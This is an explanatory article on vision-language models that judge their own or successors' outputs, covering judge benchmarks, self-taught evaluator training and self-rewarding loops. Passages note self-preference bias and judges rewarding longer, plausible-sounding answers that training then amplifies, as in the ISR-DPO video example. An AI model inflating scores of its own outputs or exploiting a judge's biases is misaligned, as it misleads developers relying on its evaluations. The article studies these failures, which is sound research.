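# Self-judging vision-language models and evaluators that improve alongside them

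## What it means for a model to judge itself

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text; some also produce images. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts, work through geometry problems from a diagram and answer questions about pictures. Developers increasingly check these answers with a model called a judge, which scores an output or picks the better of two. In self-judging, the judge is the graded model itself, an earlier or later version of it, or a model that learned to judge only from data it generated.

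Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen table with a bowl of apples and a blue mug, and a user asks what is on the table. One answer lists the apples and the mug. Another adds a pair of reading glasses, which are not in the picture. Researchers call an invented detail like this a hallucination. Reading glasses are common on kitchen tables, so a judge can catch the error only by using the image.

### Asking for a verdict

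*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways to present such a case to a judge. The paper studied text-only chatbots, but the same formats work with an image in the prompt. In single-answer grading, the judge receives the photograph, the question and one answer, and returns a score. In pairwise comparison, it receives both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives a solution to compare the answer with, here perhaps a list of what is on the table.

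Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs when there are many models to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But single scores can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when a developer replaces the judge. Pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 chose consistently in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. To reduce this bias, they asked the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

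In a small test on ten maths questions, each tried with the candidate answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 had written that solution itself, in a separate run without seeing the candidate answers. The gain therefore came from keeping a misleading answer out of view while the model worked, not from new information about the truth. An outside check would supply such information, because it tests correctness using a result that comes from neither the judge nor the graded model, such as a human label, a known answer or a program's output.

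### Three arrangements under one name

In the simplest form of self-judging, a model grades its own outputs. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one example, Self-Rewarding Language Models, a text-only method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2024. One model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A self-judging model may repeat its mistakes when it grades. If some feature of a photograph led it to wrongly report reading glasses, the same feature may lead it to accept that answer. The model may also show self-preference bias, scoring its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

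A model can instead generate its own training data for judging. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), also text-only, the model writes a better and a worse response to each human-written instruction, judges the pair, and trains only on reasoning that reached the intended verdict. Lin, Hu and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington trained a visual judge in a similar way in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025). Such a judge can grade any model, so the main worry shifts to its training examples. A "better" response with an unnoticed mistake teaches the judge to approve that mistake. If the artificial errors are cruder than those models make on their own, the judge may learn to catch only crude ones.

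When a model grades its successor, the judge may be too weak. It can miss subtle errors and mark down correct answers whose reasoning it cannot follow. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions that require reasoning about images. GPT-4o, a 2024 model often used as a grader, agreed with human experts 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 agreed 70.2% of the time. Most of the models that wrote the answers were newer than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o wrote some of them too, so the results are only suggestive about how well a model can judge its successors.

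None of these arrangements removes people entirely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that many of the text-only methods still start with a model that learned from human examples, or rely on prompts and judging formats that people wrote.

### Why the idea arose

Human judgement is slow and expensive. To build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of VLM judges, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour and had three of them look at each item. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time; clearer instructions raised that to 75%. Hu and colleagues collected about 17,700 human judgements on 5,900 pairs of generated images and illustrated texts, and only about half the pairs passed their quality checks.

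Human preference labels also become less useful as models change. Each label records which of two answers was better, and those answers came from the models available at the time. Once newer models stop making the old mistakes and start making others, the old labels are less informative. Lin and colleagues give this as a reason for doing without them. Results from Hu and colleagues offer some support. ImageReward, a scoring model trained on human preferences over generated pictures, agreed with people on 54.0% of the study's text-to-image pairs, compared with 74.4% for the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro. But part of that gap must reflect Gemini 3 Pro's greater ability, and the comparison cannot separate this from the age of the labels.

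A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues gave early evidence in favour of model judges. They wrote a set of 80 two-turn questions called MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and compared GPT-4's choices of the better answer with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among people. Both figures exclude ties, and the GPT-4 figure also excludes cases where its choice changed with the order of the answers. When all these cases are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, compared with 63% agreement among people and 33% for guessing.

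In 2023, GPT-4 could stand in for a human judge of text chat about as well as a second person could. It agreed with people around 70% of the time when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality, and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. But agreement measures shared preference, and only indirectly truth, so a judge that accepts the invented reading glasses still agrees with a person who overlooks them.

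Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, proposed a cycle in which strong VLMs become better judges, the judges select better training data, and the data produce stronger VLMs. On the project's page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), they suggested that models and judges could improve "in a self-play way". Lin and colleagues wrote of "a future self-judge that evolves alongside rapidly improving VLM capabilities". That would be a moving judge, which developers update along with the graded model, rather than a fixed judge, whose weights stay frozen while the graded model trains.

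### How researchers test judges

A test for judges uses preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. The judge has to pick the marked answer. Two such test sets appear repeatedly in work on visual judges: VL-RewardBench, with 1,250 pairs, and Multimodal RewardBench, with 5,211.

| Benchmark | Part | Pairs | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
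| VL-RewardBench | General instructions | 183 | Votes by users of an online demo, or ratings by GPT-4V; human check |
| VL-RewardBench | Hallucination | 749 | Existing datasets with inserted errors, AI ratings or human ratings; human check |
| VL-RewardBench | Reasoning | 318 | Draft labels by GPT-4o; human check against the known answer |
| Multimodal RewardBench | General correctness | 623 | Majority of three expert annotators |
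| Multimodal RewardBench | General preference | 654 | Majority of three expert annotators |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Knowledge | 630 | Known answer, plus an expert check of the reasoning |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Reasoning: maths | 514 | Known answer, plus an expert check of the reasoning |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Reasoning: coding | 582 | Correct code from existing datasets, set against faulty code |
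| Multimodal RewardBench | Safety | 1,008 | Existing labels for hateful memes; "unclear" as the right reply to questions such as whether a stranger is rich |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Short visual questions | 1,200 | Known answer, set against a wrong one |

By this count, experts labelled 2,421 of the pairs in Yasunaga and colleagues' benchmark, a little under half, though they describe it as expert-annotated. For the knowledge and maths questions, they drew ten answers from a single model and paired a right one with a wrong one, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring one model's style. They then discarded 40% of the remaining items because the reasoning behind the right answer was flawed.

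Li and colleagues built VL-RewardBench to be hard. For the general and hallucination parts, they ran four small VLMs over a large pool of existing pairs and kept only the 3,785 that all four misjudged. Human reviewers then removed pairs with wrong labels, poor images or only stylistic differences, which left 932. Invented or overlooked objects account for 531 of the 895 errors that the reviewers tagged by type.

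A judge that guesses scores 50% on both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, though their scoring rules differ. On VL-RewardBench, the judge compares each pair of answers five times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict counts. Multimodal RewardBench takes one verdict per pair, with the answers in an order that Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled when they built the set. In their later benchmark, Hu and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count the two verdicts separately, so a judge that always picks the first answer also scores 50%.

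Scores nevertheless fall well below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, got 28.3% on VL-RewardBench. Its score is low partly because it was one of the four models whose mistakes determined which pairs were included. A small model that improves to 50% on this benchmark has stopped making some of the errors it shared with those four models, but it still does no better than chance on these pairs. The scores also don't reflect everyday accuracy, since Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. A low score on Multimodal RewardBench has a different cause. Llama-3.2-11B got 20.9% on the questions about social bias because it regularly preferred an unfounded guess such as "rich" or "poor" to "unclear".

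Comparing published VL-RewardBench scores requires knowing which average each one uses. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the set, so Li and colleagues recommend the macro average, which gives each of the three parts equal weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% over all pairs and 62.5% by the macro average. Scores on the benchmark seem to reflect how useful a judge is. When Li and colleagues had six judges pick the best of eight answers to exam-style questions, the judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores brought larger gains, with correlations above 0.9 for both models that produced the answers.

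When the two benchmarks were released, the best judge on VL-RewardBench had a macro average of 62.5%, and the best on Multimodal RewardBench scored 72%. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 74 to 80% on the four tasks of Hu and colleagues' newer benchmark, where people score above 90%. The human score is high partly because Hu and colleagues had removed the pairs on which people disagreed strongly.

### Wrong verdicts and what training does with them

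A judge's accuracy does not show whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. If a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong, a judge might accept all five right answers and two of the wrong ones. The judge's true-positive rate, the share of right answers it accepts, is then 100%, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 40%. Eight of its ten verdicts are correct, but it scores the model at 70% accuracy when the real figure is 50%. A stricter judge that accepts three of the right answers and none of the wrong ones also gets eight verdicts correct, but it scores the model at 30%.

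The general relation, for a model whose true accuracy is *a*, is:

share accepted = *a* × true-positive rate + (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Such a judge overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates it for models above 75%. A model with 50% accuracy appears to have 60%, and one with 90% appears to have 84%, so a real improvement of 40 points shrinks to 24. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same arithmetic distorts win rates from pairwise comparisons.

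Anyone who knows both rates can undo the distortion by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share accepted and dividing by the difference between the two rates. In the ten-answer example, that gives (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), which is 0.5, the true accuracy. But estimating the rates takes human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get an error range narrower than ten points. The correction still works when the graded model gets more answers right, but it fails if the rates change, which could easily happen when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

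Judging errors do more lasting damage when the verdicts are used for training. In preference training, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, and a person or a judge marks one as better and another as worse. An algorithm then adjusts the weights of the model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. In a common variant, the judge scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent. If the judge picked the answer with the reading glasses, either method makes the policy more likely to report things that are not in the picture.

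## Training a vision-language judge on its own data

A developer has good reason to improve a judge before using its verdicts for training. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning a VLM on preference pairs labelled by people, or on verdicts from a larger commercial model, which itself learned from human labels. Lin and colleagues instead trained Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an open model with 11 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, on its own judgements. The model wrote answers, made some of them worse, judged the resulting pairs and learned from the judgements it got right. Nobody had to mark which judgements were right, because the researchers built each pair so that they knew in advance which answer should win.

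Their images and questions came from LLaVA-OneVision, a public collection of visual task datasets. They took about 100,000 prompts, at most 10,000 from any one dataset. They built the pairs in two ways, depending on whether a question has a short, definite answer.

### Inserting errors into long answers

Captions and other open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the model writes two answers, and one becomes the preferred answer unchanged. The model is then instructed to rewrite the other, replacing one or two specific details while keeping the length, structure and style. Some versions of the instruction also specify whether the change should come near the beginning, middle or end. For captions, Lin and colleagues varied the requested length and supplied sample captions in the styles of five well-known chatbots, so that the judge would see more than Llama's default style.

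In one example, the preferred answer describes a busy downtown area with glass skyscrapers of 40–50 storeys in afternoon sunlight. The altered answer describes a quiet suburb with brick colonial buildings of 10–15 storeys in moonlight. It changes far more than two details, so a judge could easily reject it. Other pairs are subtler and differ mainly in the colour of one object.

The method assumes that an answer with deliberate mistakes is worse than one without them. This will usually be true, but Llama-3.2-11B also invents details unprompted. For example, the preferred answer might mention reading glasses that are not on the kitchen table, while the other draft does not. Changing the colour of the mug in the other draft may then leave the two about equally bad, but the label still marks the first as better.

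### Taking a vote on short answers

Changing details works poorly for multiple-choice questions and calculations. Swapping "A" for "D" often gives a pair too easy to learn from, and it does not imitate a mistake in reasoning. For these questions, the model instead answers each one 16 times. The most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the rejected one. Lin and colleagues drop a question unless at least five answers agree. A threshold of three gave similar final performance but needed more training data, and they judged that a threshold of eight left too few questions.

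Five out of 16 is not a majority, and on multiple-choice questions this rule removes almost nothing. With four options, at least one must get five or more votes unless the votes split evenly. A model guessing at random would pass on 98.5% of these questions and on every yes-or-no question. The threshold filters more effectively when answers are numbers or short phrases, because wrong answers can vary more.

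When the model's most common answer is wrong, the pair trains the judge to prefer that mistake. How often this happens depends on the questions. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, took 16 answers per question from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The most common answer was wrong 32% of the time on a set of deliberately hard questions about photographs.

*V-Zero* (2026) uses similar votes to train a VLM's answers. *Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment via Voting and Ranking* (Wen, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) also uses them, training a VLM to rate image quality from its own comparisons between images. The resulting model beat models trained on human ratings on five of seven benchmarks, so a model's repeated judgements can contain useful information that a single judgement misses.

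### Keeping only the verdicts that come out right

The current judge receives an image *I*, a question *Q*, the preferred answer *T*⁺ and the other answer *T*⁻, with no sign of which is which. It writes several judgements, each with a passage of reasoning *R* and a verdict *D*, where *D* = 1 means that it chose *T*⁺. The judge from round *k* supplies the training set for round *k* + 1, which contains only its successes:

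training set (*k* + 1) = { (*I*, *Q*, *T*⁺, *T*⁻, *R*, *D*) : *D* = 1 }

To count, the judge must choose *T*⁺ both when it comes first and when it comes second. Lin and colleagues then fine-tune the judge to make the retained reasoning and verdicts more probable, by minimising

*L* = − Σ log *P*(*R*, *D* | *I*, *Q*, *T*⁺, *T*⁻)

where the sum runs over the training set. The new judge rules on newly generated pairs, and the cycle repeats.

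Lin and colleagues show one pair of answers at several stages of this process. The photograph shows a red double-decker bus on a town street. The preferred answer, about 150 words long, describes a red bus, and the altered answer, about 110 words long, describes a blue one. In the first round, the judge picked the right answer for a bad reason. It wrote that both were accurate but that the red-bus answer was "more detailed and engaging". By the third round, it wrote that the bus is red and that the other answer gets the colour wrong.

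The first-round judgement passes the filter because the filter checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. Swapping the order of the answers guards against position bias, but not against a preference for longer or more detailed answers. The reasoning does seem to have improved with training. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, Lin and colleagues found the later reasoning better in 11 (55%) and the earlier reasoning better in two (10%).

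The filter also discards every pair that the judge keeps getting wrong. If a judge could not tell red buses from blue ones at all, pairs like this one would give it nothing reliable to learn from, and the weakness could last through every round. The share of data that survived the filter rose from 19% with the starting model to 43% by the fourth round. A judge that guessed at random once for each order would keep 25% of the pairs. The starting model kept fewer, probably because it often chose by position, though the comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues sampled several judgements per pair.

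### Results over four rounds

After each round, Lin and colleagues tested the judge on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. All figures below are percentages, and the averages weight each category equally.

| Judge on VL-RewardBench | Average | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B before training | 38.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 |
| Round 1 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
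| Round 2 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| Round 3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 |
| Round 4 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 53.9 | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

| Judge on Multimodal RewardBench | Average | General | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
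| Llama-3.2-11B before training | 49.9 | 59.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| Round 1 | 51.9 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 65.1 |
| Round 2 | 52.1 | 59.1 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 30.4 | 69.3 |
| Round 3 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 | 70.1 |
| Round 4 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 55.6 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 61.8 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 51.9 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1 | 65.2 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 85.6 |
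| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 65.8 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 87.2 |

The average score on VL-RewardBench rose by 15.5 points, a relative gain of 40.5%, and the average on Multimodal RewardBench rose by 4.0 points, or 8.0%. Some relative gains in the paper's text are smaller than those calculated from its table, apparently because Lin and colleagues divided by the final score instead of the starting score. The text gives 7.5% instead of 8.0% for the Multimodal RewardBench average, 40.9% instead of 69% for hallucination, and 18.0% instead of 22% for short visual questions. The abstract gives a final score of 51% on VL-RewardBench, which is also lower than the score in the table. Weighting the categories by their number of pairs does not explain the difference, since that gives 53.3%.

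The gains look less impressive next to the 50% expected from guessing. On the general and hallucination pairs, which were selected because small models misjudged them, the judge's accuracy rose from about 30% to just over 50%. On the reasoning pairs, which were not selected this way, it rose from 54.9% to 59.6%, or about 15 more correct verdicts out of 318.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Li and colleagues, who built VL-RewardBench, had measured the same Llama model at 42.8%, taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair. The gain would be 11 points from that baseline. The scores for the three larger models match those published by Li and colleagues and by Yasunaga and colleagues, so the table probably combines results from different test runs.

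In the third round, the VL-RewardBench average fell from 52.1% to 48.8%, almost entirely because the hallucination score dropped from 52.9% to 42.6%. The hallucination drop amounts to about 77 of 749 verdicts, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of test pairs. It appears in Lin and colleagues' own table and contradicts their description of the gains on general and hallucination pairs as monotonic. The fourth round recovered most of the loss on hallucination.

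After four rounds, the 11B judge matched Llama-3.2-90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VL-RewardBench but scored well below GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored below all three. It beat all three in only one of the eight categories across the two benchmarks, VL-RewardBench's general instructions, and its lead over GPT-4o there was about two pairs out of 183. The three models date from 2024, and newer models are much better judges. Still, matching a model eight times its size on one benchmark is an achievement for a model that learned from its own output.

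### Why majority answers taught more than correct ones

The datasets in LLaVA-OneVision come with known answers, so Lin and colleagues also tried a version of the method for short questions in which the preferred answer matched the answer key and the other did not. Majority voting produced a better judge than the answer key did, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's short visual questions.

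Majority-vote labels led to higher scores than the answer key partly because they yielded more training data. The judge agreed with the majority label more often than with the answer key, so more judgements survived the filter. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority-vote data to the same size in each round, the scores fell but stayed above those from the answer key.

The extra data probably includes some wrong judgements. The judge and the answer-writer began as the same model, so the judge is likely to accept the answer that the model gives most often. When that answer is wrong, the majority method still marks it as better, the judge's verdict matches, and the mistake enters the training set. A filter that used an answer key would reject the same judgement.

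Lin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap arises because a correct verdict can hide poor reasoning. In their example, two answers transcribe a long number from an image, and one has an extra zero. The judge correctly picks the other answer, but only because that answer describes the font and layout, and it never mentions the extra zero. They suggest that majority voting may favour sounder reasoning, but say they cannot confirm this. The bus example gives some reason for doubt, because a judgement with poor reasoning also passed the filter there, which used no answer key.

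The difficulty of the questions may also explain the advantage of majority voting. The answer-key method can use a correct answer that the model reached only once in 16 tries, perhaps by luck. A judge with the same abilities is unlikely to reason well about such a question, even if it picks the right answer. Majority voting favours answers that the model can reach repeatedly, and the model's reasoning about those may be better training material. If so, the advantage of majority voting should shrink for a model that often gives the same wrong answer.

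### Where the judge failed to improve

Safety accuracy fell from 31.7% to 28.9% in the first round and ended at 32.9%. With about 1,000 safety pairs, the overall gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues point out that they never asked the model to produce biased or toxic answers, so the training pairs contained few examples of what this category tests. In about half the safety pairs, the right answer is "unclear", and inserting false details into captions does little to teach a judge that declining to guess can be better.

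Scores on these questions can also reflect a judge's preference about answer length. Li, Fan and colleagues trained judges of different sizes with the same method, and one scored 99.8% on the social-bias pairs while a larger one scored 18.7%. They traced the gap to one judge preferring longer answers and the other shorter ones. Even a large improvement in this category might therefore have been weak evidence about safety.

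The judge's accuracy on the general category of Multimodal RewardBench barely changed, from 59.0% before training to 59.1% after, but it rose on some parts and fell on others. On questions about whether an answer is correct, accuracy rose from 54% to 64% for instructions from the VisIT-Bench dataset. For long captions of images from the NoCaps dataset, it fell from 58% to 52%. Lin and colleagues suspect that their training images did not prepare the judge for the wider variety of objects and scenes in NoCaps.

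That is plausible, but the errors may matter as much as the images. The NoCaps captions came from six VLMs and contained mistakes those models made unprompted, whereas the judge was trained on mistakes that Llama inserted on request. Testing the judge on captions of NoCaps images with deliberately inserted errors could separate the two explanations.

The method also needed human labels to decide when to stop training. Lin and colleagues planned to stop once either benchmark improved by less than 1% over three consecutive rounds, and they saw diminishing returns after the fourth. People had labelled or checked many of the pairs in both benchmarks. The same benchmarks supplied the final scores, and stopping one round earlier would have reduced the gain in the VL-RewardBench average from 15.5 points to 10.5. Choosing a stopping point this way can therefore make the result look better than it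 would on fresh data. Someone using the method on a new kind of image, with no labelled benchmark, would need another way to notice a bad round.

### How the text-only version differed

Lin and colleagues adapted their loop from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, which used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model. To produce the worse answer in each pair, that model writes a slightly different instruction and answers it well, which gives a competent answer that misses the point of the original instruction. Training on these pairs gave a score of 83.8% on RewardBench, a text-only test for judges, compared with 80.7% when the model wrote a bad answer on request.

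The text judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over five rounds, improving in each one. The same model trained on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0% after four rounds. Gains on other tests were smaller. For example, agreement with people on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

The text judge also had help from a different model, Mixtral, which wrote the answer pairs and supplied the judgements for the first round. That round produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench. Lin and colleagues used one model throughout, so theirs is a stricter test of self-training. They also fine-tuned the previous round's judge each time, while *Self-Taught Evaluators* retrained the original model on the new data. Starting again from the original model prevents damage to the weights in one round from carrying over to the next. This may be one reason the text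 judge improved more steadily, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The safety results are harder to reconcile. The text judge's safety score rose from 69.2% to 91.5%, although its training prompts came from a reasoning category. The visual judge also had no training aimed at safety, but its score barely changed. This could be because the text model was much larger and started well above chance, or because the two safety benchmarks test different things.

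### Inserted errors and real ones

In October 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues published a more controlled version of error insertion. They took captions from the web and used simple rules, rather than a model, to change a single fact in each, such as turning a red fence blue. They then trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL model to score the original caption above the altered one. The good captions did not come from the model, so this is not strictly self-judging, but it shows what a judge can learn from inserted errors when the two answers are otherwise almost identical.

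The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% over all pairs on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It scored 81.0% on hallucination pairs but only 47.5% on general instructions. Some of the hallucination pairs contain inserted errors, so this training resembles part of the test. This similarity may also have helped Lin and colleagues' judge.

Li, Fan and colleagues avoided model-written answers because a judge can learn to recognise the writer if people write the good captions and a model writes the bad ones. When they trained a judge on such pairs, it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and tended to pick captions with more invented objects. Lin and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the same model wrote both answers. But they altered a separate draft, so the two answers could still differ in length and content, as the bus captions did.

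Li, Fan and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for inserting errors, showing in a simplified model that a judge can learn the right ranking even when some of the original captions are wrong. If a share *η* of the originals is right, the accurate answer ends up ahead by log(*η* / (1 − *η*)), which is positive as long as more than half are right. The result applies to altered copies of the same caption. Lin and colleagues altered a different draft, which adds differences that the calculation leaves out.

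Li, Fan and colleagues had their judges choose the best of 16 answers from a VLM, and the judges with higher benchmark scores did not reliably choose better. Li and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation between benchmark scores and performance in a similar test on exam questions, using judges that write out their verdicts. The results may differ because of the type of judge, the tasks or the models that produced the answers.

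Training on real errors gave a more useful judge. Li, Fan and colleagues collected answers from the VLM, used automatic checks to separate right from wrong, and trained the scoring layer on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong answers. When this judge chose among the VLM's captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than with the VLM's default captions. Judges trained on inserted errors brought no clear improvement on captions. The same kind of object check supplied training labels and measured the reduction, so the improvement applies to absent objects and not to every kind of caption error. On VL-RewardBench, however, the new judge scored 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two judges trained on inserted errors.

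### What remains of the suggestion about a future self-judge

Lin and colleagues trained a judge and measured its accuracy, but they did not use it to improve a VLM. The model that wrote the answers stayed the same throughout. Their experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that a self-judge can improve along with the models it grades, as they suggest in closing. To test this, researchers would need to train a VLM on the judge's verdicts, check that its answers had improved, and then use the improved model to write pairs for the next judge.

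The results do support a more modest version of the idea, in which a developer reruns the method whenever a new model appears, without collecting new preference labels. Data generation and training took about 400 GPU-hours, while Lin and colleagues estimate that equivalent human labels would cost $500,000 to $1 million. The new judge would train on the new model's answers, which should help with the problem of outdated labels.

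But a new model's answers would bring new mistakes into the training data, and the method labels only the errors that the model inserts on request and the answers that lose a vote. If the new model regularly misreads a certain kind of chart, both of its drafts may contain the misreading, and most of its 16 answers may agree on it. The judge would then have little chance to learn that the reading is wrong.

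## Feeding a model's verdicts back into its own training

Lin and colleagues stopped once they had a better judge. Other researchers have used a judge's scores to train the model it was made from. The model answers a prompt several times, the judge scores the answers, and training shifts the model towards the highest-scoring ones. The updated model then answers the next prompts, and in many designs it also scores them.

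Two algorithms do the training in most of these systems. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs. Given a prompt *x*, a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, it minimises

*L* = − log σ( *β* log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability a frozen reference copy gives to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the model stays to the reference copy. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

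In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model gives several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more probable. If a judge overrates every answer by the same amount, subtracting the average cancels the error, but it doesn't correct mistakes in how the judge ranks the answers.

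### Self-reward with text

The best-known early loop used only text. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) started from Llama 2 70B and trained three successive models. The first came from ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading. A model had written the reasoning and scores for the grading, and the researchers kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers as people had.

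The first model then began judging its own answers. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the first model wrote four answers to each, gave every answer three scores out of five, and averaged them. DPO on 3,964 pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced the second model. The second model then generated the 6,942 pairs used to train the third.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9% for the first model to 15.4% for the second and 20.4% for the third. Answers improved in most categories, but not in mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better, and they expect the effect to level off. GPT-4 did not score the training pairs, so the evaluation came from outside the training loop, but it measured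 preference more than correctness.

In this loop, the model learned to grade from the initial human data alone. Later rounds trained it to answer, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also text-only, describes a loop that trains the judging too. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method picked the answer whose scores varied most, and the model compared its own judgements of that answer to decide which followed the scoring rules better. The best and worst judgements then formed a preference pair for training.

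The judge tended to favour longer answers, so the method also had to stop answers from growing longer. It took the shortest of the answers scored near the top as the better one, and the longest of those scored near the bottom as the worse one.

After four rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without judge training. GPT-4 again graded the answers. Training the judge added only 0.6 points after three rounds but 4.0 points after four, even though the method trained judging directly only in the first two. The benefit may be delayed, but the evidence for this comes largely from one round.

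### When the judge has to watch a video

A model judging text can find most of what it needs in the prompt and the answer, but a model judging answers about an image also needs to check them against the image. It can often judge correctly without checking, because answers that sound plausible are often right. If it rewards answers for sounding plausible, each round of training makes the next answers sound more plausible without tying them more closely to the image.

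In *ISR-DPO*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. The model had first been trained on existing preference data. In each further round, it wrote two answers to each of 17,000 video prompts, picked the one it judged better and trained on the pairs with DPO. In the plain version of this loop, the model relied on its knowledge of language when judging and preferred longer answers. In one example, the first-round answer is short and accurate. The ninth-round answer is longer and includes text that does appear on screen, but also irrelevant details and assumptions.

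Their remedy was to have the model describe the video before judging. In round *t*, the current model π*ₜ* watches the video *V* with the previous round's description at hand and writes a new one:

*cₜ* ~ π*ₜ*(*V*, *cₜ*₋₁)

The model then compares the two answers, with both the video and the description in its prompt. Its choices agreed with those of human annotators 75.0% of the time with the description, but only 59.0% of the time without it, a little better than chance. The added descriptions also kept the model's answers shorter.

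The description adds no information beyond what is in the video. It probably helps for the same reason that GPT-4 graded maths better after writing its own solution. But the same model writes the description, so if it hallucinates the reading glasses there too, the description could make the judge more likely to accept them.

Average accuracy on seven sets of video questions rose from 70.2% before self-judging began to 75.7% after four rounds and 77.0% after eight. These sets come with reference answers, so the measured gain doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts.

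### A model that writes its own questions

The loops above relied on prompts from elsewhere and began with human rankings or other preference data. In *VisPlay*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave their models nothing but about 47,000 images from the web. They made two copies of one VLM, a questioner that writes questions about an image and a solver (which they call the reasoner) that answers them. The solver's most common answer serves as the correct one, as in Lin and colleagues' vote on short answers, so neither copy writes a verdict.

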